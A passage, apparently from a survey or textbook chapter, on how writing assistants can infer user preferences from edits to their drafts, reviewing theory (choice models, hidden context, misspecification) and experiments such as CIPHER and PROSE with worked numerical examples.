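$$P(y' \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')},$$

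leaving out the context to save space. The balance equation lets us replace $q(y' \mid y)$ with $\pi^*(y')$ and $q(y \mid y')$ with $\pi^*(y)$, since only their ratio matters. Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ then cancels every $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

$$P(y' \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-c(y')/\beta}}{e^{-c(y')/\beta} + e^{-c(y)/\beta}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\beta}\right).$$

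One edit is thus noisy evidence that the user prefers the revised text. If the two texts would need equal editing, the user is equally likely to choose either. If the draft would need $\beta \ln 2$ (about $0.69\beta$) more tokens of editing than the revised text, the user chooses the revised text with probability 2/3. If a learner starts with even odds on which text has an advantage of that size, one edit should move the odds to 2 to 1 in favor of the revised text. Five edits in the same direction would move them to 32 to 1, if the edits are independent and come from the same context.

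Suppose the model writes the two closings equally often, and the organizer changes "Best regards" to "Thanks" 80% of the time and the reverse 5% of the time. Each change edits 2 tokens, so the organizer edits an average of 1.6 tokens when the model writes "Best regards" and 0.1 when it writes "Thanks". "Thanks" wins 94% of the votes (0.80/0.85), and the balance equation holds if $\beta$ is 0.54. If the model instead writes "Best regards" nine times out of ten and the organizer's habits stay the same, "Thanks" wins 99% of the votes and $\beta$ has to be 0.30. The proofs assume $\beta$ is known, but its value depends on how often the model writes each closing as well as on the user.

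The equation also implies that users with no preference lean toward the model's habits. If two closings need equal editing, the user must change the one the model writes less often into the more common one more often than the reverse. It's hard to see why an indifferent user should do this. Misra and colleagues construct an artificial user who satisfies the assumption and leave the study of real users to later work.

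### What the model of the user leaves out

The probabilities $q$ don't represent the user's reasons, and they stay the same throughout the log. Three organizers might each replace "Best regards" half the time. One writes "Thanks" only to friends, who are half the recipients, but the context doesn't show who is a friend. Another left "Best regards" alone for the first half of the term, then changed their mind and replaced it every time. The third doesn't care and rewords it at random. The theory assigns all three the same $q$, the same costs and the same ideal model, although only the third would be content with that model.

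The proofs treat the log as independent draws from one distribution, so the order of the edits carries no information, even though in practice it would reveal a change of mind. Order can't recover a fact that was never logged, such as a friend's name. A log that pools many people without recording who made each edit has the same problem, so the ideal model is the one that suits the pool on average.

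### Choosing among trained models as edits arrive

Misra and colleagues propose a partial remedy for a user who behaves differently from those in the log. They train several models in advance, one by imitation, one by comparison and one on the sum of the two objectives, and let the new user's edits decide which to use. The choice is a bandit problem, the standard name for repeatedly choosing among options whose payoffs one learns only by trying them. After using each model once, the assistant picks the one with the lowest value of

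$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}},$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the total edit distance the model has caused so far, $N(\pi)$ is how often the assistant has used it, and $t$ is the current round. The subtracted term is large for a model with few trials, so the assistant keeps testing models that it knows little about. With $\alpha = 150$, the value in the experiments, suppose that one model has averaged 40 tokens of editing over 60 drafts and another 60 tokens over 10 drafts. Their scores are about 0 and −38, so the assistant uses the worse-looking model next.

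This rule uses only the size of each edit and doesn't require interpreting it, so one edit slightly shifts an average and changes no stored belief about closings. But the rule ignores context, so it can't learn to use one model for friends and another for professors. It also averages over the whole history, so it adapts slowly when the user's preferences change.

Misra and colleagues ran their experiments on two writing tasks from Gao and colleagues, summaries and emails. A simulated user, played by the language model Qwen 3 32B, edited drafts by the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to fit a hidden list of preferences that varied with the kind of source article. The context didn't name the kind, but a model could work it out from the article. The training logs contained 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails and came from either a strong user, who enforced every preference on the list, or a weak user, who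 enforced a random few each time. The test user was always strong. The table gives the average edit distance over 200 test drafts as a share of the draft's length, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | Emails, trained on strong user | Emails, trained on weak user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
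| imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| comparison (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| bandit over the three | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for imitation fit the theory. On summaries, imitation nearly halved the editing when the training user was strong but achieved almost nothing when that user was weak. The weak user wanted the same things as the strong one but asked for only some of them in any one edit, so the revised texts still had many faults, which imitation copied. Comparison did better than imitation with the weak user, but with the strong user it made summaries worse than no training did, which the bounds don't explain. Misra and colleagues report that their DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed the repetition for every method.

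To see what happens when the person changes, they replaced the test user with another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Every figure in the table fell, including those for the untrained model, so the new user apparently edited less. The ranking of the methods changed little. Across both test users, the bandit was not the best method in any of the eight settings, but its largest shortfall from the best was smaller than any other method's. That shortfall was 0.159 with the first test user and 0.086 with the second, against 0.161 and 0.096 for the combined objectives. With three runs per setting, those differences are within the noise. More importantly, the new user worked from the same lists of preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the trained models can serve someone who edits differently, but it did not test them on someone with different tastes or on the same person after a change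 of mind.

### What the user could have written instead

Imitation and comparison differ in what they assume about the alternatives. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) build a general theory of feedback to robots around this difference. They model any act of feedback, from a demonstration to pressing the off switch, as a choice from a set of options. The probability of each choice follows the formula for the children's toys, with each option's value multiplied by a number $\kappa$ for how reliably the person picks what they value most. When a person pushes a robot's arm onto a new path, Jeon and colleagues call the push a correction if the set contains every push the person could have made, and an improvement if it contains only the old path and the new one.

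The set of options changes what the edit to "Thanks" shows. Suppose there are ten possible closings. The organizer might dislike "Best regards" and value the other nine equally, each at $\ln 16$ more than "Best regards". Or they might like "Thanks" and value it at $\ln 16$ more than each of the other nine. With $\kappa = 1$ and only the draft and the revised text in the set, the edit has a probability of 16/17 under both hypotheses, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. If the organizer considered all ten closings, the probabilities are 16/145, or 0.11, for the dislike and 16/25, or 0.64, for the liking. The edit then favours a liking for "Thanks" by almost 6 to 1.

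Nobody sees which options the organizer considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing wrong can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person values. A hurried organizer probably typed the first acceptable closing that came to mind, while one who tried three versions chose from a larger set. Software that logs keystrokes could record the discarded versions, which are missing from a log of drafts and final texts.

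A robot also needs a rule for what a push at one point implies for the rest of its path. Jeon and colleagues use one that smoothly bends the path near the push. Text has no comparable rule. Changing the closing to "Thanks" may or may not imply that "Dear Jack" should become "Hi Jack".

### Separating preferences from errors

All these models assume that people mostly edit toward what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what a learner can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes every bias and slip. The learner sees only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line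 proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward.

An organizer who always replaces "Best regards" with "Thanks" may want "Thanks" and act on it, may have no preference and follow a habit, or may want "Best regards" and reliably do the opposite of what they want. The last reading is absurd, but no number of edits can rule it out. The problem remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. In the worst case, the loss from acting on a wrong guess is at least half the largest possible loss.

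*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* argues that the usual response, preferring the simplest explanation, also fails. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how they act on it). The explanation that people want whatever they do is among the simplest, because it adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, but it leaves no room for mistakes. A sensible account with some wants and some biases is longer, and reversing both the reward and the planner gives an account of about the same length with the opposite wants. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and the paper relies on an intuitive notion of a reasonable language.

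The result leaves room for inferring preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative" assumptions that it can't get from observation. They point out that people often agree on when someone else is being irrational, so people must share such assumptions. The balance equation is an assumption of this kind. For edits, the practical difficulty is repeated errors. Random slips average out over a long log, but an organizer who has always misjudged how cold "Best regards" sounds to others will make the same edit every time, and the log can't show whether the edit reflects a taste or a mistake.

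### When part of the context is hidden

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied a more general version of the case of the organizer whose friends don't appear in the record. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's feedback but is missing from the learner's input, such as the person's identity, their mood, the day of the week or the standard they were applying. They ask what values result when a learner assigns each option a single value and fits those values to comparisons, as training on preferences usually does.

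They prove that the fitted values rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. Suppose 60% of an organizer's emails go to friends, for whom they prefer "Thanks" to "Best regards" and "Best regards" to "Kind regards". The rest go to eminent strangers, for whom they prefer "Best regards" to "Kind regards" and "Kind regards" to "Thanks". If the comparisons cover only "Thanks" and "Best regards", "Thanks" wins 60% of them and the learner ranks it first. If they cover all three closings, "Thanks" still wins 60% on average, but "Best regards" wins 40% against "Thanks" and all of them against "Kind regards". That averages 70%, so the learner ranks "Best regards" first. Adding "Kind regards" changes the order of the other two, although the organizer's tastes are the same and they always prefer "Best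 regards" to "Kind regards".

Comparisons also omit how much each choice matters. If "Thanks" pleases a friend a little and offends a stranger a lot, "Best regards" is the better closing on average, but a learner given only the winner of each comparison will choose "Thanks". Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Measuring the size of the edit would not fix this, since changing the closing takes 2 tokens whether the recipient is a friend or a stranger.

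The learned ranking is still correct if hidden context only adds reasonably well-behaved noise that is independent for each option and has the same distribution for all of them. A mood that makes someone a little erratic about every wording may add noise of this kind, but a context-specific need does not, because the recipient shifts the value of particular closings in particular directions. The exact Borda result assumes randomly chosen pairs, whereas every logged edit pairs the model's own draft with the user's revision, so for edits the result shows what kind of distortion to expect but not how large it will be.

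A learner can at least detect that it is missing a relevant fact. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of values to each option instead of a single value, then compute how much of the variation in value the visible features explain. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers that raters had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. In one version of their method, the visible features explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were merged without telling the learner which was which. A wide range of values for "Thanks" would likewise give a writing assistant reason not to apply it everywhere, but it wouldn't reveal that the missing fact is friendship.

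### Learning less from an edit that fits nothing

A learner can estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains a correction, rather than assume that one of them must be right. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this into a robot arm that moves cups around a kitchen. The robot knows a few features a person might care about, such as the cup's distance from the table, and learns a weight for each. It also infers $\kappa$ from the choice formula, which is no longer fixed. $\kappa$ is high for a weighting that makes sense of the correction. If the correction looks random under every weighting, $\kappa$ is low for all of them, which suggests that the person cares about something that isn't on the list. In one simulated example, a demonstration kept the cup away from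 the person's body, a feature the robot lacked. The robot spread its belief almost evenly over the weightings, with the lowest values of $\kappa$.

Full inference is too slow while the arm is moving, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes it straight down. Someone who pushes mostly sideways could have lowered it by the same amount with much less force, so the height is probably not what they care about. From this comparison the robot computes the probability $w$ that its features can explain the correction, and updates its weights $\theta$ by

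$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - s\,w\,(\Phi_{\text{corrected}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}),$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the feature values along a path and $s$ for the step size. With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary rule, which assumes that every correction is explicable. With $w = 0.2$ the robot learns a fifth as much, and with $w = 0$ it learns nothing. When a person tilted a coffee mug upright, a robot that knew only about height and used the ordinary rule learned false weights for height and began to oscillate. The new rule mostly prevented this. It did not teach the robot to keep mugs upright.

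The comparison of efforts could also work for text, though Bobu and colleagues tested it only on robot arms. Suppose a learner considers "prefers shorter emails", and the organizer rewrites a 30-word paragraph as a different one of 28 words. The edit does shorten the paragraph, but the organizer replaced 25 words when deleting two would have been enough, so it should count very little as evidence for that preference. A developer could also use the weight $w$ to estimate the probability of "something else" in a list of explanations, instead of reserving a probability for it in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimated $w$ from sessions in which they had told people what to aim for, so they knew which corrections the robot's features could explain. A developer would need a similar set of edits with known reasons.

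Edits that no hypothesis explains are harder to detect with a language model than with the robot's short list of features, because the model can write a phrase to suit almost any edit, such as "prefers warm but brief closings in first requests to peers". Bobu and colleagues expect this problem with richer sets of hypotheses, where a missing preference is mistaken for slight noise. They propose gathering more corrections, since some hypothesis may fit each one but eventually none will fit them all. With text, it would also help to test whether the edit can be predicted from the draft and the phrase, because describing an edit afterwards is much easier.

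They suggest that a robot that can't explain a correction should either stop and ask, if it is working on a task with the person, or ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring corrections is riskier for a writing assistant that checks edits against a list of stored preferences. The assistant can't use the list to explain the first edit that expresses a new preference, so if it discarded every edit it couldn't explain, it would never add to the list. It could instead leave the list unchanged but keep the edit on record, to see whether a later one resembles it.

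## Experiments that infer a preference from every edit

Bobu and colleagues' robot arm can avoid learning from a push that fits none of its hypotheses. The writing assistant in the first experiments on edits, which Gao and colleagues built in 2024 on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, has no such option. Whenever a user changes a draft by more than a small tolerance, the assistant writes down a preference that would explain the change.

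Gao and colleagues call the general set-up, with its rounds of drafting and editing, PRELUDE ("preference learning from user's direct edits"), and they propose an algorithm for it called CIPHER. They decided against retraining the model for each user, because that gets expensive with millions of users and could undo the safety testing done before release. CIPHER leaves GPT-4 unchanged and keeps a history of short phrases, which a user could also read and correct.

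### From an edit to a stored phrase

Round $t$ goes as follows:

1. An encoder, a smaller model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, converts the new context $x_t$ into a vector $\phi(x_t)$.
2. CIPHER finds the $k$ past contexts whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction and fetches the phrase stored with each.
3. If $k$ is more than 1, GPT-4 merges these phrases into one inferred preference $f_t$. If $k = 1$, the single phrase becomes $f_t$. In the first round the history is empty, and so is $f_t$.
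4. GPT-4 writes the draft from $x_t$ and $f_t$.
5. The user revises the draft, at a cost of $c_t$ tokens.
6. If $c_t$ is at most a tolerance $\delta$, CIPHER stores $f_t$ again, this time with the new context. If $c_t$ is larger, GPT-4 reads the draft and the revised text and writes a new phrase to explain the difference, and CIPHER stores that phrase instead.

After the email to Jack, the history might contain the phrase "prefers short, friendly closings", stored with the vector for a request about seminar dates, but not the edit itself. This saves memory and keeps later prompts short. However, if a later edit suggests the inferred preference was wrong, nobody can go back to the original edit to check.

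The encoder's measure of similarity determines a phrase's scope, which had 32 candidates for the email to Jack. A phrase applies wherever a new context is close to the old one. The encoder compares the text of the contexts, so it may treat a request for dates sent to an eminent professor as very similar to the request to Jack, even if the organizer thinks the recipient matters far more than the topic. Later edits can add phrases to the history, but they can't change which emails count as similar.

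CIPHER treats an edit within the tolerance as confirmation of the old preference. Gao and colleagues included the tolerance because GPT-4, when asked to explain a tiny edit, answers that the user has no preference, which is wrong when the draft was good because it followed the preference. But storing the old phrase again gives an untouched draft the same weight as a correction, whereas in the earlier calculation for the organizer it counted for far less than a second correction. Suppose one edit produces "informal", and the organizer, in a hurry, leaves the next four similar drafts alone. The history now has five entries for "informal", all from one edit. If the organizer makes the sixth draft more formal, the seventh will probably still be informal, since at least four of the five phrases that CIPHER retrieves will be "informal" and the merging prompt asks for the "most represented" preferences.

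The wording of the prompt that explains an edit also matters. It asks for the user's "generic preference" in style and formatting, and tells GPT-4 to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used". The word "generic" pushes the answer from the particular change toward a rule, and the prompt, unlike Long and colleagues' instructions, doesn't give GPT-4 the option of finding nothing to learn. Asking for widely used preferences works like a prior that favours common tastes. That is reasonable for a new user, but it works against the unusual tastes that make it worth learning about a particular person.

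### A user played by GPT-4

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes. GPT-4 also simulated the user, whose preferred style depended only on the document's source.

| Task | Source | Imagined occasion | Style the user wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| summary | news article | telling children about politics | a playful, positive story in short sentences |
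| summary | Reddit post | material for a fictional character | brief, emotional, addressed to "you" |
| summary | Wikipedia page | taking notes | brief bullet points, built alike |
| summary | abstract of a paper | promoting the paper | a tweet in simple English, with emojis |
| summary | film review | getting the main opinions fast | short questions and answers |
| email | post about a personal problem | writing to friends | informal and short, with no closing |
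| email | review of a paper | writing to a colleague | casual, positive and clear, with a call to action |
| email | tweet about a paper | networking with researchers | personal but professional, with a thankful closing |
| email | summary of a paper | reporting to superiors | structured and respectful, with a professional closing |

In the email rows, the right closing depends on the recipient, which is a version of the organizer's problem. The assistant isn't told a document's source and has to infer it from the text. Each run has 200 rounds divided equally among the sources, with 40 documents from each source for summaries and 50 for emails, in mixed order.

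GPT-4 simulates the user in two steps. It first answers yes or no to whether the draft suits someone who wants the given style, and only if the answer is no does a second prompt have it revise the draft to fit. Gao and colleagues added the yes-or-no step because GPT-4, when simply told to edit, always changed something, even in drafts that already had the right style. *PREDICT* (2024) objects that the question has no clear answer when a draft meets only part of a preference, and that a draft the user accepts receives no penalty, however much better it could have been.

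The second prompt contains the draft and the style but not the original document, so this user cannot correct facts. The edits are also large. In one example, the draft is a plain paragraph about a diamond robbery in New York, and the revised version begins "Once upon a time" and retells the crime as a bedtime story. Without any learning, the user changes an average of 241 tokens per summary and 156 per email. One rewrite of that size shows far more than changing "Best regards" to "Thanks", so these experiments probably overstate what a learner could get from a typical single edit.

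### One preference for every document

The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is the share of rounds in which an automatic measure of wording similarity rated the inferred preference closer to the true preference for that kind of document than to the preference for any other kind. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20 on summaries and 0.25 on emails. MPNET and BERT are the two encoders.

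| Method | Tokens edited, summaries | Accuracy, summaries | Tokens edited, emails | Accuracy, emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1.000 | 1,851 | 1.000 |
| CIPHER, k = 5, MPNET | 32,974 | 0.478 | 10,058 | 0.467 |
| CIPHER, k = 1, MPNET | 33,926 | 0.520 | 10,781 | 0.435 |
| CIPHER, k = 5, BERT | 35,811 | 0.478 | 8,391 | 0.363 |
| CIPHER, k = 1, BERT | 37,637 | 0.565 | 12,634 | 0.487 |
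| five similar past edits in the prompt, MPNET | 38,560 | none | 32,405 | none |
| the same, with a phrase inferred on the spot | 40,747 | 0.230 | 24,292 | 0.300 |
| no learning | 48,269 | none | 31,103 | none |
| one preference, inferred again each round | 57,915 | 0.233 | 26,852 | 0.243 |
| one preference from the first five edits | 65,218 | 0.218 | 24,562 | 0.263 |

The bottom row shows over-generalization most clearly. The assistant infers one preference from the first five edits and applies it to the remaining 195 documents. The user then edits 35% more on summaries, but 21% less on emails, than with an assistant that learns nothing.

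The summary figure is unreliable on its own. Its standard deviation across the three runs was 17,466 tokens, presumably because the result depended on which five documents came first. The version that infers its single preference again each round had a much smaller standard deviation, 2,210, and it also did worse than no learning. The paper describes that version as using all past edits, while the conference slides by Gao and colleagues describe it as using the most recent few, which better fits the number of tokens it used.

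The earlier rule, that applying a preference is worthwhile when $p > c/(b+c)$, helps explain why the two tasks differ. A phrase that never changes can fit at most one kind of summary in five, so $p$ is about 0.2, which agrees with the accuracy of 0.218. Drafting with the true preference saves about 208 tokens per summary, so $b$ is about 208. If the fixed phrase saved that much on a fifth of the documents and the total was still 17,000 tokens worse, each wrong application must have added about 160 tokens compared with a neutral draft, so $c$ is about 160. The threshold is then 0.44, so applying the style is worthwhile only if the user wants it in more than 44% of documents. The same calculation for emails gives a $c$ of only about 4 tokens and a threshold of 0.03.

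This arithmetic is crude because a phrase can partly suit several kinds of document, but that alone can't explain the gap between 160 and 4. A bedtime story is nearly useless to someone who wants bullet points, while an email in the wrong one of four fairly similar tones needs only slightly more editing than a generic one. The harm from over-generalizing therefore depends heavily on how much the user's wishes in different contexts conflict, which a learner can't know from one edit.

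### What limiting the scope gained

The best version of CIPHER reduced editing by just under a third on summaries and by 73% on emails. That is 37% of the reduction that drafting with the true preference would have achieved on summaries, and 78% on emails. The email result comes from the variant that needed the least editing of four tested on the same runs, and the amount of editing varied by 3,038 tokens from run to run, so a developer who had to pick an encoder in advance should expect a somewhat smaller reduction.

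Writing a phrase for each edit seems to help. The method that pastes five similar past edits straight into the prompt has at least as much evidence, but did worse on both tasks. On emails, with MPNET, it did slightly worse than no learning. It also used about 800,000 input and output tokens on summaries, compared with 300,000 for CIPHER and 150,000 for no learning. Asking GPT-4 to read five edits together, state the preference and write the new text in one reply was barely more accurate than guessing. So GPT-4 apparently does better when it explains edits one by one and merges the explanations afterwards than when it explains five together, though the combined prompt also gave it more to do at once.

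The email result is harder to interpret than it looks, because CIPHER appears to have reduced editing the most on the task where its retrieval was no better than chance. Gao and colleagues counted how often a retrieved context came from the same kind of source as the new one. The share was between 66% and 82% on summaries, depending on the encoder and on $k$, but only about 26% on emails, which is what picking past emails at random would give.

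The count is hard to reconcile with the accuracy scores, though. With $k = 1$ the assistant uses the phrase stored with the retrieved email, so under random retrieval the phrase should fit about a quarter of the time, but the reported accuracies are 0.435 and 0.487. One source contains personal posts and the other three contain texts about research papers, so an encoder that could only tell these two kinds of text apart would already match about half of the time. The retrieval figures for email may be wrong. Until someone checks, it's unclear whether the savings on email came from applying preferences in the right contexts or from phrases that suit most emails reasonably well.

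### One past edit or five

With $k = 1$, CIPHER bases the style of the next draft on a single past edit. Each phrase in the history then comes from exactly one edit, because CIPHER either writes it from the latest edit or copies it from the nearest earlier entry.

Using a single phrase did nearly as well as merging five. With MPNET on summaries, the totals were 33,926 for $k = 1$ and 32,974 for $k = 5$, a difference of 3%. Merging five phrases gave the lower total in all four pairings of task and encoder, but only one gap is large (12,634 against 8,391 on emails with BERT), and with three runs each it is hard to say how much of that is luck. The results also varied less between runs with five phrases, at least for MPNET on summaries, where the variation was 4,000 tokens at $k = 1$ and 195 at $k = 5$. This would be expected if merging protects against the occasional bad phrase, but the BERT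 summaries show no such pattern.

In three of the four pairings, however, the phrase from a single past edit was more accurate than the merged one, for example 0.520 against 0.478 on summaries with MPNET. Gao and colleagues report two findings that could explain this. The single nearest document came from the right source more often than the five nearest did (82% against 76%), and merging tends to lose detail. When some of the five phrases specified a second-person narrative and others only a narrative, the merged phrase often dropped the second person. A less specific phrase scores lower but does less harm when it is applied to the wrong document, so merging can reduce the number of tokens edited even as it lowers accuracy.

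Merging probably helps in another way. The prompt used to explain an edit includes the draft and the revised text but not the phrase that guided the draft. Suppose a draft has bullet points because the stored phrase called for them, and the user only shortens it. GPT-4 may then write "concise" without mentioning bullet points, and with $k = 1$ the next similar document may come out as a paragraph. With $k = 5$, the bullet points would stay because the older entries mention them.

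### Where the phrases fell short

Gao and colleagues examined the failures of the $k = 5$, MPNET version on summaries. The most common problem was in inferring a preference from an edit, not in retrieving or merging preferences. The inferred preference was typically right but incomplete. GPT-4 could infer "concise" but often missed that the user wanted brief texts or short sentences. It also often missed the preference for the second person, and it had trouble with subtler preferences such as "immersive", "inquisitive" or "skillful foreshadowing".

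Perhaps no reader could infer some of these preferences from an edit. If someone rewrites a summary as a lively tweet, "inquisitive" is only one of several descriptions that fit the result equally well. The instruction to stick to widely used preferences probably made "skillful foreshadowing" harder to infer.

The sampled phrases also suggest that preferences for one kind of document were carried over to another. For Wikipedia pages, a phrase from round 19 included bullet points "with a Narrative Q&A Style", although the Q&A style was the preference for film reviews. The later samples dropped it. But for abstracts, the phrases from rounds 20, 111 and 193 all include bullet points, which are not part of the true preference. GPT-4 tended to infer "whimsical" from the news stories for children, but the word also appears in the phrases for abstracts and film reviews.

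This is anecdotal, since Gao and colleagues picked three phrases per source at random, but such additions plausibly last because of how the simulated user checks drafts. It compares each draft with a list of wishes, and nothing on the list for abstracts rules out bullet points. A draft with both bullet points and emojis may well pass, and CIPHER then stores the whole phrase again, including the preference for bullet points that the user never had. According to the slides, the learned preferences are more accurate than the baselines, with "much space for improvement".

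### Small tests with people

Gao and colleagues also asked seven people from their own circle to judge the summaries. The evaluators saw 15 pairs of texts, each pair shown with the style the reader was supposed to want, and chose the text they liked better. The majority preferred CIPHER's text to that of the method with pasted edits in 11 of the 15 pairs (73.3%). Against drafts written with the true preference, CIPHER's reported win rate was 23.7%. This is probably a misprint, since no whole number of wins out of 15 gives that figure (four would be 26.7%), but CIPHER clearly lost most of the pairs.

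In the other test, three people edited 20 texts, some from CIPHER and some written with the true preference, without knowing which was which. The researchers gave them the preferred style and told them to leave a text alone if it already matched. They left 60% of CIPHER's texts and 76.7% of the others unchanged, and on average each person changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's texts and 98 in the others.

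These totals are low compared with the simulated user's. If each method supplied half of the texts, people changed about 21 tokens per CIPHER text, while the simulated user changed an average of 165. Early rounds, when CIPHER had little to go on, could explain part of that gap. But people also changed less when drafts were written with the true preference, about 10 tokens compared with 33, and early rounds can't explain that gap because there was nothing to learn. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people who are assigned a preference still edit much more lightly than GPT-4 does, which gives a learning method less evidence.

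Nobody in either test edited according to their own taste, and CIPHER learned nothing from these people. The tests show that people could recognize the styles in CIPHER's drafts, but not whether CIPHER could infer a preference from a person's edit.

### A user without slips or second thoughts

Only one of the four explanations for an edit occurs in these experiments. Every edit follows from a context-specific need, which the document's source fixes in advance. The simulated user never overlooks a fault because it is tired, never edits on a whim after judging a draft good, and wants the same thing in round 200 as in round 1. Some of the changed words are arbitrary because GPT-4 tends to reword text, but the edit as a whole always has a reason. An assistant in these experiments is therefore right to draw a lesson from every edit, and holding back would only delay its learning.

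Misra and colleagues, who reused the two tasks, also tested their procedure on users who edit differently, but such a user can still be perfectly consistent, and people probably aren't. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) calls it plausible that editing a summary, instead of writing one from scratch, affects human editors more than simulated ones.

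CIPHER's steps give some idea of how it would handle a user who edits less consistently. With $k = 1$, it would store a slip as a preference and apply it to the most similar document that came next. With $k = 5$, the other four phrases would usually outweigh the slip, so merging should matter more with real users than the 3% difference suggests.

A change in the user's preference would be worse. If the user tired of bullet points halfway through a run, after 20 Wikipedia pages, CIPHER would retrieve both old and new entries because it selects them by similarity, regardless of date. If old and new entries were equally likely to be close matches, phrases reflecting the new preference would usually make up most of the five only after another 20 pages, when the run would be over.

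## Methods that wait for more evidence before keeping a preference

CIPHER writes a phrase after every sizeable edit and never checks it against anything else the user has written. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) add such a check in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. Their method, PROSE ("preference reasoning by observing and synthesizing examples"), keeps a preference only if the user's earlier texts support it.

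In PROSE, the user and the assistant each write the same email or summary independently, and the method learns by comparing the two texts instead of using the user's edits to a draft.

### How PROSE checks a preference

For each new piece of writing, PROSE works as follows:

1. It fetches up to three relevant earlier samples of the user's writing, with the preferences it stored for each. A language model merges these preferences into one description.
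2. The model writes its own text from the description.
3. If the text differs from the user's, the model compares the two, revises the description with as few changes as possible, and writes again. This continues until the texts match, the description stops changing or the model has made five revisions.
4. The model splits every version of the description into components, such as "use emojis".
5. For each component, the model reads each of the earlier samples and judges whether it strongly confirms the component (2), somewhat confirms it (1), is neutral (0), somewhat contradicts it (−1) or strongly contradicts it (−2).
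6. PROSE averages the scores, deletes every component whose average is below a threshold $v$, and stores the rest with the new sample.

Step 3 tests the description, because the model has to use it to produce a text like the user's. But repeated revision also fits the description to the details of that one text. In one example, the true preferences included archaic language and the style of a podcast. By the fifth revision, the description also included titles "evoking transformation and mystery" and endings with "harmony and enlightenment". The scoring in step 5 is meant to remove such additions.

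Suppose the seminar organizer has written three emails to speakers and now writes a fourth. After the revisions, the description includes the two components below, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Component | First email | Second email | Third email | Average | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sign off with "Thanks" | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.67 | kept |
| describe the lecture room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | deleted |

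A threshold of 0.25 would keep both components, and 0.75 would delete both. The average also doesn't show why the third email scored −2. If that email went to an eminent professor and ended with "Best regards", the −2 is the best evidence the learner has that "Thanks" depends on the recipient, but PROSE uses it only to lower the score.

Neutral scores have a similar problem. A preference for writing dates with the weekday first scores 0 on every email without a date. If only one of three earlier emails has a date, the preference can average at most 0.67. Lucas and colleagues' experiment with toys suggests that it would be better to average only over the texts where the preference could have shown.

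PROSE doesn't wait for much evidence. If the component is "add a postscript" and an email without one counts as neutral, one postscript among three earlier emails gives a score of 0.67, which is enough to keep the preference at a threshold of 0.25 or 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 requires two. With the same invented rates as for closings, an organizer who likes postscripts adds one 80% of the time and any other organizer 5% of the time. Requiring one earlier postscript then keeps a real preference 99% of the time and one inferred from a chance postscript 14% of the time, while requiring two lowers these rates to 90% and less than 1%.

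### What the check added

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on PLUME, a benchmark they built from the same summary and email tasks that Gao and colleagues used. GPT-4o simulated five users who write summaries and four who write emails, each with four preferences, such as "use emojis" or "be sharply critical". The assistant saw five samples from each user. Four language models each served as the assistant in five runs.

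A judge, also GPT-4o, gave two scores. Preference similarity measures how closely the inferred description matches the true one, from 0 ("not at all similar") to 4 ("extremely similar"). Compliance measures how clearly the assistant's text shows each true preference, from −2 to 2. The table gives averages over both tasks and all four models.

| Method | Preference similarity | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
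| true preferences in the prompt | 3.87 | 1.83 |
| PROSE plus the user's samples in the prompt | 1.37 | 1.49 |
| the user's samples in the prompt, no description | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| PROSE | 1.49 | 1.07 |
| PROSE without the check against earlier samples | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| PROSE, comparing every revision with the first draft | 1.43 | 0.98 |
| PROSE, one inference from the draft and the user's text | 1.47 | 0.76 |
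| PROSE, one inference from the user's text alone | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| CIPHER's procedure with PROSE's prompts | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| CIPHER, k = 1 | 1.44 | 0.14 |
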